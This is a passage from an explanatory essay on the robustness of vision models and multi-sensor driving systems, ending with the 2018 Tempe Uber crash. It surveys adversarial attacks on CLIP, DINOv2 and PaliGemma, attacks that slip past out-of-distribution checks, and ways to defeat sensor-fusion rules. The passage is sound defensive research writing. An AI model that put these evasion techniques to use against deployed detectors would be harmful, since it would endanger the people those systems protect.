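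To avoid the overfitting, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training from the start on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web pictures. Adversarial training often takes five to ten times as much computing, so they began with small pictures and a two-step attack, then moved to larger pictures and more steps. The resulting network, ΔCLIP, processed about 5.8 billion samples in training. Under attacks of 4/255, it classified 60.0 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, while standard CLIP scored zero.

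They say performance on clean pictures drops little or not at all, but they compare their model with a smaller network. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) provides a closer match, CLIPA, which is an ordinary CLIP model of the same size, resolution and data source.

| Huge CLIP, 336 pixels | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA, ordinary training | 81.8 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 94.4 |
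| ΔCLIP, adversarial training | 74.8 | 46.1 | 63.3 | 91.3 |

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar things. ΔCLIP is only 3 points behind CLIPA on those, but 14 behind on ObjectNet and nearly 37 behind on ImageNet-A. Some of the gap may have other causes, because CLIPA was trained on more than twice as many samples, with different captions and training objectives.

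An older CLIPA model, the same size as ΔCLIP but trained on different data, helps to separate these possibilities. It nearly matches ΔCLIP on renditions (91.3 percent for both) and sketches (68.4 percent against 68.3), and is three points better on ordinary ImageNet. But it leads by 20 points on ImageNet-A, despite its lower input resolution. General undertraining would probably have hurt ΔCLIP on renditions too, so the trade-off seems to persist at web scale, although ΔCLIP did do better on ImageNet-A than any of the four large models with extra training.

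### Gains and losses on ordinary photographs

Averages also hide how many individual images a defence corrects. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The adversarially trained network corrected 2,140 of the ordinary network's mistakes but misclassified 5,002 images that the ordinary one had got right. Replacing the ordinary network would therefore lose about 2.3 correct answers for each one gained. Both networks were right on 33,071 images and wrong on 9,787.

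Zhang and colleagues filtered fine detail out of these 2,140 "jammed" images to show that it had misled the ordinary network, which then classified 31.8 percent of them correctly. But they had selected these images because the network got them wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and could only rise. The same filter also caused errors on 14.9 percent of the images that both networks had got right, which meant about 4,900 new errors compared with 680 corrected ones.

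The argument needs a comparison between two ordinary networks, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. Two copies trained from different random starting points also make somewhat different mistakes, so each would correct some of the other's. If a second ordinary ResNet-50 also corrected 2,140 mistakes, we could learn nothing about robustness from that number.

Their own figures suggest how the missing control, a second ordinary network, might perform. As the limit on the length of the training perturbations fell from 3 to 1 to 0.5, the number of corrected images rose from 1,807 to 2,140 to 2,317, and the number lost fell from 8,463 to 3,803. The corrections followed the same trend in two other network designs and with a different kind of limit. At a limit of zero, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. If the trend continues to that point, a second ordinary network would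 correct at least as many mistakes as the robust ones did and lose far fewer images.

Other results also indicate that many of the jammed images are probably borderline cases, which would no longer jam with a slightly different network or view. Trimming 2 percent from the edges of each picture moved 738 images out of the jammed set and 873 new ones in. Different network designs shared few jammed images, typically less than 15 percent of their combined set. Misleading detail may be the cause for some images, but the experiment can't yet show how many.

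### Which natural inputs benefit

The natural inputs most likely to benefit are those whose fine detail is corrupted but whose broad pattern still shows the right answer, such as images with sensor noise, pixelation or heavy compression. These corruptions resemble the changes used in the inner loop of training, where the network learned to give less weight to fine detail, and doing the same helps here.

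The same pattern appears with small changes between neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues scored networks on their worst answer within short runs of nearly identical frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their ordinary accuracy would predict) of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. Most had lost so much ordinary accuracy, however, that they still did no better than undefended networks. Among the ResNet-50 models, relative robustness (the difference in accuracy on these runs from an undefended model) averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points.

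Adversarial training can help with renditions, which is more surprising because a sculpture of a dog differs from a photograph by far more than 8/255. The sculpture keeps the dog's outline but loses the fur, so a network that has learned to rely less on texture may classify it better. One adversarially trained network in Taori and colleagues' study scored 5.7 points higher on ImageNet-R than its undefended counterpart. This advantage disappears with web-scale data, as CLIPA's lead over ΔCLIP shows, presumably because an ordinary network's training data then includes many sculptures.

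Adversarial training tends to hurt when an image's broad pattern is misleading. Fog and low contrast alter that pattern directly, and an unusual background is a strong, stable cue for the wrong answer. The crisp packet at Kenwood High School is probably another example, if the position of the student's hand caused the alert, because a pose is a large feature that no small perturbation would remove.

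Adversarial training may do more harm than good overall if the inputs it helps with are rare. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy by 15 points on pictures with shot noise and lowered it by 9 points on clean ones. If all errors count equally, it reduces total errors only when more than about 37 percent of the pictures are that noisy, and noise that common is hardly a rare event. Training on plain noise gained more and lost less, so it reduces total errors once more than about 9 percent are noisy. An engineer worried only about a grainy night-time camera would do better to train on grainy pictures.

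## Do defences against freak inputs help against attackers?

To help a detector cope with fog, odd angles and unfamiliar objects, engineers can train it on more varied data, let it abstain when an input looks strange, or combine several networks. These methods reduce natural errors, and some reduce them a lot. So far they have done little to stop an attacker who can compute a perturbation against the finished system. But many real attackers don't compute perturbations, and the same methods do help against them.

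### More data and bigger networks

The simplest way to prepare a network for unfamiliar scenes is to train it on more and better chosen pictures, so that fewer scenes are unfamiliar. The gains can be large. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 correctly classifies 79.0 percent of ObjectNet's oddly angled household objects, compared with 66.4 percent for DINOv2, and has a lower error score on artificially corrupted pictures (19.6 against 24.1). SigLIP 2 nearly matches DINOv3 on ObjectNet (78.6 percent) but has a much higher error score on corrupted pictures (30.0).

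Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the effect of training data from that of network size. They took 36 networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and tested them on pictures altered in ways such as random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns and blur. They measured the share of correct answers that became wrong after the alterations. With ten times as much training data, that share was 3.2 percentage points lower. But networks trained on more data also tend to be larger. After allowing for size, the drop was only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many parameters. At 0.46 points per tenfold increase in data, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the share by only about two points.

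Zimmerli and colleagues call their alterations black-box attacks because applying them requires no knowledge of the network. But they tested every network on the same alterations and didn't search for the ones each network handled worst. Their results are therefore a better measure of how well networks tolerate varied inputs than of how well they resist attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

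### What gradient attacks do to current networks

Other researchers have run those attacks on networks of the same generation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) tested CLIP with the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2 and PaliGemma in *Dithering Defense*. PaliGemma is a Google model that answers questions about pictures and uses SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, to process them. None of the networks in this table had any defence.

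| Network | Test | Attack and largest change | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 76.5 | 0.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| CLIP, large | 513 ImageNet pictures | PGD, 50 steps, 8/255 | 100 | 0.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | Average of six image sets | PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 | 61.3 | 5.9 | *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* |
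| DINOv2, small | Everyday objects | PGD, 50 steps, 3/255 | 94.9 | 0.0 | Belousov and colleagues |
| PaliGemma | Yes/no questions | PGD, 50 steps, 3/255 | 95.9 | 82.4 | Belousov and colleagues |
| PaliGemma | Open questions | PGD, 50 steps, 3/255 | 77.1 | 51.8 | Belousov and colleagues |

The large CLIP starts at 100 percent because Wang and colleagues kept only pictures that all seven networks in their comparison classified correctly. PaliGemma looks sturdier than the rest, but its attackers only pushed the image encoder's output away from its normal value, without aiming at a wrong answer. Even a model given no image would get many yes/no questions right. A stronger attack with the same goal reduced PaliGemma's accuracy on open questions to 32.7 percent.

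The clearest evidence about network size comes from DINOv2. Belousov and colleagues tested versions with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters on finding pictures of the same landmark. On clean pictures, the score rose with size from 84.5 to 88.9 percent. But the larger versions were just as easy to break, and all three scored below 1.6 percent under every attack.

None of these studies ran gradient attacks on DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. DINOv2 collapsed at every size, so DINOv3 is unlikely to resist them, but somebody should measure it. Good accuracy on strange photographs can't replace that test. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP classified 30.3 percent of ImageNet-A correctly before a PGD attack and none of it afterwards.

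Networks trained on perturbations did keep some accuracy. The best adversarially trained CLIP in Wang and colleagues' comparison classified 30.4 percent of the 513 pictures correctly. The best ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 78.8 percent on clean pictures to 58.9 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Belousov and colleagues propose a defence that needs no retraining. Before a picture reaches the network, a program rounds each colour to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels (a printing technique called dithering) and blurs the result. With three levels per colour, the small DINOv2 model kept 79.6 percent accuracy under the strongest attack by someone unaware of the defence, and 77.3 percent when the attacker knew about it.

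The second figure may overstate the defence's strength, because there are reasons to doubt that the informed attack was a good one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the simpler attack, so such a result means that the search for errors went badly. In the tests by Belousov and colleagues, one version of the informed attack left the undefended network with 91.6 percent accuracy, while the uninformed attack left it with 0.4 percent. They do report the defence's worst result across ten versions, but as they describe it, the attack imitates only the rounding and omits the blur, a simple calculation that an attacker could also include. Accuracy against a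 competent attacker could be far below 77 percent. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 earlier defences that turned out to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

### Practising on altered pictures

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each picture, for example cropped, recoloured or partly covered, that keep the original label. It can work very well on the alterations it includes, and on some it doesn't, as AutoAugment's results in fog showed.

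Zimmerli and colleagues tested how far such training carries over. They briefly trained three ResNet-50 networks further on a set of pictures, half of which had a faint geometric pattern laid over them. One network came close to human accuracy on a simple ten-category test with patterned pictures. The training also helped with patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but it failed with patterns in new colours. An attacker can choose colours that the training left out, whereas natural clutter has no particular tendency to appear in them.

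Listing alterations by hand is difficult when the change is something like snow on a road sign. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops training with learned models of natural variation. The engineer first trains a separate network, G, to turn pictures taken in one condition into pictures that look as if they came from another. A setting δ controls the result, such as how heavy the snow is. The classifier's weights θ then come from solving

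min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(G(x, δ), y; θ) ].

This is the formula for adversarial training, except that the program searches for the snowfall that causes the most error instead of the worst pixel changes. Robey reports that a family of methods for distribution shift, some of which use learned models of this sort, achieved state-of-the-art results in medical imaging, molecular identification and image classification.

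How much this helps against an attacker depends on what the attacker can change. If δ is a single number, G turns each photograph into a series of pictures running from light snow to heavy. An attacker who can alter pixels controls 150,528 numbers, and training on the worst picture in one such series gives no assurance about the other changes that attacker could make. But the intruder who waits for a foggy day can vary only the amount of fog, and training on the worst fog is the right preparation for that intruder, provided that G's fog looks like real fog.

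### Letting the system abstain

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a familiarity score and makes the system abstain, or ask a person, when the score is too low. It can only catch freak inputs that look unfamiliar. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 would probably have passed, because on radar it looked like a missile the system was built to recognise. Objects from classes a classifier was never trained on can also look familiar to it, as the near-chance detection scores on ImageNet-O showed.

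The simplest familiarity score is the network's confidence in its answer, and an ordinary attack defeats it even when it isn't designed to. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how often this score rated a randomly chosen attacked picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, but confidence scored 0.023 against changes of up to 8/255. The attack made the network so confident in its wrong answers that attacked pictures nearly always looked more trustworthy than clean ones.

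A better check is whether the answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly. This check scored 0.73 against the same attack, but the score fell to 0.05 when the researchers let the attacker aim for stable answers as well as wrong ones. The check still made the attack harder, since having to meet both goals lowered its success rate.

*TriScore* (2026) combines three kinds of check and reports the share of inputs that the network gets wrong and the check fails to flag, which is the figure that matters most to a defender. The threshold used in these tests flagged 5 percent of ordinary pictures.

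| Network | Attacker ignores the check (%) | Attacker targets the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 86.5 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 99.3 |

Swin-T looked the safest of the four networks until the attacker took the check into account, and then it was the least safe. The middle column is therefore a poor guide to choosing a network. The same pictures got past five standard checks at least 99 percent of the time, although the attacker had not targeted those checks.

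Abstention also gives attackers a second target. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes attacks that manipulate the familiarity score directly. An attacker can get a foreign object past the check by making it look familiar. Making ordinary objects look foreign causes no wrong answers, but it could overload the human reviewers or bring a car to a halt. Adversarial training of the classifier doesn't fix this by itself. *HALO* (2025) concludes from a small experiment with two-dimensional data that the network must also be trained on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

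Ideas from attack research can still improve abstention on natural inputs. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that uses a small perturbation to lower each input's familiarity score as far as possible. The scores of familiar inputs tend to fall less than those of unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them widens. The method works best with adversarially trained networks, so this is one of the few cases where robustness to perturbations may help with freak inputs.

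### Several networks voting

An ensemble combines several networks' answers for the same picture. If three networks each misclassify 10 percent of pictures, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8 percent. But real networks share many errors. On ImageNet-A, for example, DenseNet-121 failed on 98 percent of the pictures that ResNet-50 had failed on, so a vote between networks of that generation would have gained almost nothing there.

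An attacker with a copy of the ensemble can treat it as one large network and follow the gradient of its average score. Suppose an ensemble averages four linear gun detectors like the one above, whose weights are +0.01 or −0.01 with unrelated signs, and each detector gives the photograph of the gun a score of 3. Many of the weights partly cancel in the average, so their typical size falls from 0.01 to 0.00375. Changing every number in the photograph by one 8-bit step now lowers the score by 2.2, instead of 5.9 for a single detector, and the ensemble still reports the gun. Changing every number by two steps, which is still invisible, lowers the score by 4.4, and the ensemble no longer reports the gun.

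Networks that learn from similar data have related weights, so the real gain is probably smaller. It should be largest against very weak attacks, because those mostly exploit the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found, which affect one network but not similar ones.

Combining different networks helps more if the attacker has prepared for the wrong one. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) studied detectors of AI-generated images built on different public networks. Perturbations made for other networks fooled the detector based on DINOv2 only 8 to 10 percent of the time, whereas attacks carried over between CLIP and Swin about 56 percent of the time. Adding DINOv2 to an ensemble might therefore stop someone who had prepared an attack on CLIP alone. But DINOv2 is free to download, so an attacker who guesses that it is in use can include it when preparing the attack.

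### Why fewer natural errors may not be enough

Better training can greatly reduce the number of errors without removing all those within an attacker's reach. If each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there are 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰, possible pictures that look the same. If the network were wrong on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, nobody would ever find an error by sampling, but more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ errors would remain, and an attacker with the gradient wouldn't have to sample. Similarly, under the formula that links the error rate in noise to the distance to the nearest error, a ten-thousandfold cut in the error rate only about doubled the distance. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network failed on fewer than one test input in 100 million.

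They disagree about the implications. Most think a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill more of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow, a co-author, argues in the same paper that this volume seldom matters for security, and that what matters is whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many networks. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered picture from each photograph. Together those pictures fill no volume, but an undefended network misclassifies nearly all of them. Goodfellow's view fits the DINOv2 results better, because the larger versions made fewer ordinary errors but the attacks still fooled them.

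### Attackers who compute nothing

All of this assumes an attacker who starts with somebody else's picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found the same assumption in well over fifty papers on defences, but could not find a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes invisible. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers build their images from scratch. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so a car that can cope with a missing sign is protected against both accidents and attacks of this kind.

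Gilmer and colleagues call the crudest attack the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary inputs without altering them and hopes the system gets one wrong. The researchers collected examples from people who had posted about fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The things that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

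Protection against small perturbations can make it easier for an attacker to cause an error by picking ordinary pictures at random. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied adversarial training, the error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 10.8 to 18.1 percent, so such an attacker would need about five or six tries on average instead of nine. The protection also does not extend to changes that anyone can see. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break when they could change each pixel only up to a set limit. They drew a random straight line across each digit, and half the time they needed six attempts or fewer to cause an error.

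Current systems have similar weaknesses. Saxena and colleagues tested nine recent models that answer questions about pictures. On one benchmark, turning a picture upside down hurt performance more than 39 of 42 kinds of severe corruption. Someone uploading a forbidden picture could turn it upside down in a second, and viewers could turn it back.

Natural robustness protects against these attackers because it leaves them fewer errors to exploit. How much it helps depends on how many tries they get. If a website bans users the first time it catches them uploading a forbidden picture, cutting the error rate on such uploads from 10 to 1 percent stops nine out of ten of the attackers who would have succeeded on their first try. If attackers can test pictures on their own copy of the filter, the same improvement means they have to test about 100 pictures instead of 10, which is no obstacle.

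With misleading written labels, a natural error and an attack can look much alike. A network trained on web pictures and their captions can often guess the caption by reading words in the picture, because packaging and signs often name the object shown. This method fails when the words don't match the object. Such mismatches happen without any attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that many shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Anyone can also create a mismatch deliberately by writing a word on paper and sticking it to an object.

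In the audit by Jia and colleagues, the CLIP models with adversarial training correctly classified only 31.6 percent of the photographs with misleading labels. SigLIP 2, which has no special protection against attackers, did best in nearly all of the audit's conditions, and Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better targeted training data is the reason. For a detector likely to face handwritten labels, that kind of training looks like a better choice than adversarial training. Average accuracy over a fixed set of labels will still overstate the detector's safety, because an attacker can choose the words, try several labels, and keep using the one that works.

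## When several sensors fail together

Every network in an ensemble receives the same image, so anything that corrupts the image can make them all fail. Different kinds of sensor provide stronger backup. A radar can detect a car that fog hides from a camera, and a sticker that causes a camera-based system to misclassify an object doesn't change the shape that a lidar measures. Two different sensors seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one judgement, should therefore help against both accidents and attacks, though it helps less the more often the sensors' mistakes coincide.

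### Ways of combining sensor data

Cameras record colour and texture in fine detail but don't measure distance. Lidar measures distance directly, but its points become sparser further away and don't record colour. Radar works well in rain and fog and also measures speed, but its resolution is low.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against self-driving cars, distinguishes early fusion from late fusion. Early fusion merges nearly raw data. For example, a program can work out where each lidar point would appear in the camera picture and give the point the colour found there. A single network then looks for objects among the coloured points. This requires very precise alignment. If the recorded camera angle is wrong by one degree, the colours land half a metre off at a distance of 30 metres, which is enough to give points on a pedestrian the colours of the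 road.

Late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and merges the outputs. If the lidar and camera detectors each draw a box, and the boxes overlap enough, the program treats them as one object. Engineers can see which sensor detected what, but by the time the program merges the outputs, it has lost any evidence too faint to trigger either detector.

Feature-level fusion falls in between, and many recent driving systems use it. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example. BEVFusion uses a separate network to extract features from each sensor's data, then places both sets of features on a map of the surroundings as seen from above. Lidar features already have positions. For each camera feature, the network estimates how likely the object is to be at each of several distances and spreads the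 feature along the line of sight in proportion. If it estimates a 70 percent chance that the object is 20 metres away and a 30 percent chance that it is 25 metres away, 0.7 of the feature goes on the map at 20 metres and 0.3 at 25. Another network then detects objects from the combined map. Because the system never produces a separate result for each sensor, it is hard to tell from outside how much its answer depends on each one.

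### Shared causes

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same object is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

A common-cause failure is one event that makes several supposedly independent channels fail together, such as a snow squall or a power fault. With p for the miss rate of each channel and β for the share of its misses that come from a shared cause,

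P(both miss) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)².

If β is 5 percent, shared causes account for 50 joint misses per million objects and coincidence accounts for 0.9. Both sensors therefore miss the same object about 51 times as often as they would if all failures were independent, even though 95 percent of each sensor's failures are independent.

Engineers who don't know this can easily spend money on the wrong improvements. Eliminating every independent failure would lower the joint miss rate by less than 2 percent, whereas halving the share of failures with a common cause would nearly halve it. Adding a third channel with the same miss rate would reduce the joint rate to one in a billion if all three channels failed independently, but if the shared causes also affect the third channel, the rate stays at about 50 in a million.

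This can happen whenever some conditions are hard for both channels, even if no single fault disables both. Suppose that fog is present for 1 percent of objects, that each channel misses 9 percent of objects in fog and 0.01 percent in clear air, and that the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each channel still misses about one object in 1,000 overall. But both miss 0.81 percent of the objects in fog, which comes to 81 joint misses per million objects overall.

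Tests of each sensor alone can't show whether the sensors' failures share a cause. Testers have to collect cases in which one sensor failed and check whether the other failed too. Out of 1,000 objects that the camera missed, the lidar should also miss about one if the failures are independent, and about 51 if 5 percent of the camera's misses have a cause that affects both sensors. Analysts could easily tell these results apart, but they would need about a million objects to find 1,000 camera misses.

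### Alarm if either, or only if both

Two channels will sometimes disagree, so the system needs a rule for those cases. The table compares simple rules, assuming that each channel misses one real object in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one empty scene in 1,000. The figures in brackets assume that 5 percent of misses and 5 percent of false alarms have a cause shared by all the channels.

| Rule | Misses per million objects | False alarms per million empty scenes | To hide an object, fool | To fake an object, fool |
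|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 | That sensor | That sensor |
| Alarm if either | 1 (51) | 1,999 (1,949) | Both | Either one |
| Alarm only if both | 1,999 (1,949) | 1 (51) | Either one | Both |
| Alarm if two of three | 3 (53) | 3 (53) | Any two | Any two |

With two sensors, raising an alarm when either one detects a threat nearly eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms, and requiring both to detect it does the reverse. Petrov's crew did something close to requiring both in 1983 when they looked for a launch in the sensor picture, though the picture and the alarm came from the same satellite system. Two-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error, but it requires a third sensor, and most of the improvement is lost when the sensors' errors have shared causes.

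The rules matter even more when someone is attacking. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker can hide the obstacle by fooling whichever sensor is easier to fool, so adding a weak sensor makes hiding easier. The camera is often the weak one. Khan and colleagues found that attacks requiring no inside knowledge of the system were largely confined to cameras, whereas research attacks on lidar and radar mostly assumed that the attacker knew how the system worked. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide it, but someone who wants the car to brake for nothing needs to fool only one.

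A network that fuses features learns its own way to resolve conflicts between sensors. It may behave like one of these rules for some objects and like another for others, and engineers may be able to find out which only by testing it with corrupted sensor data.

### Corrupted, missing and misaligned sensors

Kumar and colleagues did this with a trained BEVFusion model and the nuScenes driving scenes. They blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns of real dirt on lenses, and deleted lidar points at random. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones.

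| Sensors used | Clean data | Camera soiled | 90% of lidar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35.6 | 20.9 | |
| Lidar | 64.7 | | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Fusion helped when most of the lidar points were gone. The fused detector scored 50.1, well above either the clean camera or the damaged lidar alone. The lidar was also robust to moderate losses, as the fused score fell only to about 64 with 60 percent of the lidar points deleted.

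Kumar and colleagues degraded only one sensor at a time, so the other could always compensate. They deleted lidar points to imitate fog and heavy rain, but real fog and rain would also affect the camera. Deleting points evenly across the scene is also a simplification, because lidar loses distant objects first in bad weather.

Removing a sensor is a harsher test. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) compared BEVFusion with their own variant and with UniBEV, an earlier design meant to handle missing sensors.

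| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion found almost nothing, because it had never learned to work without it. The camera images still contained plenty of information, since BEVFusion scored 35.6 in Kumar and colleagues' camera-only test. If the lidar failed in a car with this detector, the camera would be almost useless as a backup.

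Essl and colleagues also tested five kinds of corruption from MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that degrades nuScenes data at three levels of severity. Here they used the nuScenes detection score, which also accounts for errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed. BEVFusion scored 70.3 on clean data. At the highest severity, its score fell to 30.5 when the lidar lost laser beams, 34.5 in fog, 42.4 when the sensors were misaligned in space, 46.8 when they were misaligned in time, and 49.9 with motion blur.

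Misalignment is unusual because each sensor may be working perfectly, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the fault. The same BEVFusion scored 53.6 with no camera, 11 points better than with a badly misaligned one. If the misalignment left the lidar's own measurements correct, the detector would have done better to ignore the camera.

Bad weather can degrade camera and lidar data at the same time. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports results on nuScenes scenes with simulated weather. In fog, mean average precision fell from 59.3 to 43.8 for the lidar detector CenterPoint, from 34.7 to 27.9 for the camera detector DETR3D, and from 68.5 to 54.1 for BEVFusion, which uses both sensors. BEVFusion's loss was 14 points, compared with 3 when Kumar and colleagues soiled only the camera, though the two tests may not have been equally severe.

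*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a fused detector, Focals Conv-F, tested on a corrupted version of KITTI, an older driving dataset. The detector's average precision for cars was 85.9 on clean data and stayed at 80 or above when random noise affected just one sensor. It fell to 34.6 in snow, 42.0 in rain and 45.1 in fog. Shared causes may not explain the whole difference, because much of the damage apparently came from bad camera data that the detector kept using. Adding a small network that corrected the camera's features before fusion raised the score in snow to 54.7, while a similar correction to the lidar features raised it only to 38.8.

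### When another sensor makes things worse

Bad data from one sensor can therefore do more harm than no data. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) measured this by adding a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar, 3D-LRF and L4DR. It compared the results on K-Radar, a set of drives in real weather, according to how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera's view. The scores are average precision for locating cars as seen from above.

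| Detector | Clear view | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera with RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera with RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

When the camera's view was fully obscured, 3D-LRF scored 13 points lower with the camera than without it. Ideally, it would have ignored the camera and lost nothing. Over all weather conditions, adding the camera in this way still helped slightly, raising 3D-LRF from 64.5 to 65.7 and L4DR from 77.5 to 77.8, so these averages alone do not reveal the loss. Only nine of the 58 drives had a fully obscured view, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but both detectors scored lower with the camera in those conditions.

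The rows without a camera give some evidence of a shared cause. L4DR fell from 77.0 to 59.0 on the drives where the camera's view was fully obscured, even though it wasn't using a camera. The weather that blinded the camera had probably also weakened the lidar and radar. A camera meant as a backup for them would then fail when the car needed it most. (These drives may also have had more difficult traffic.)

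Park and colleagues' remedy, RAF, estimates how reliable each part of the picture is and scales down the camera's features where reliability is low. It multiplies the features by 0.2 + 0.8·R, where R is the estimated reliability, between 0 and 1. This removed nearly all the harm in both detectors. But the network had to learn reliability from examples of clear and obscured pictures. When they instead trained it to set the weights based only on how well it found cars, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4.

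### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, carried lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, the system reported no sensor faults and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Between detection and impact, the car slowed from 44 mph to 39 mph.

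The system combined data from all three kinds of sensor to classify each object, giving priority to some sources and to recent observations. It then predicted where the object would go, based partly on how objects of that type usually move. The investigators reconstructed the system's classifications and predictions from the recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
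| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
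| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The label changes mattered more because, after each one, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The woman had been walking steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds, but each time her label changed, the program treated her as a newly detected object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Neither rule predicted that someone with a bicycle would cross it.

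By the time the program detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it couldn't avoid a collision within the braking limits that Uber had set. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real or let the human operator take over. It sounded an alert only after this delay, and then planned a gradual slowdown because the design didn't allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

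The car's stopping distance shows which of these delays mattered most. The program limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 45 mph, stopping within those limits takes about 42 metres. When the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre if the program had predicted her path correctly then. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres away, and braking within the limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard at 1.2 seconds, and the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph.

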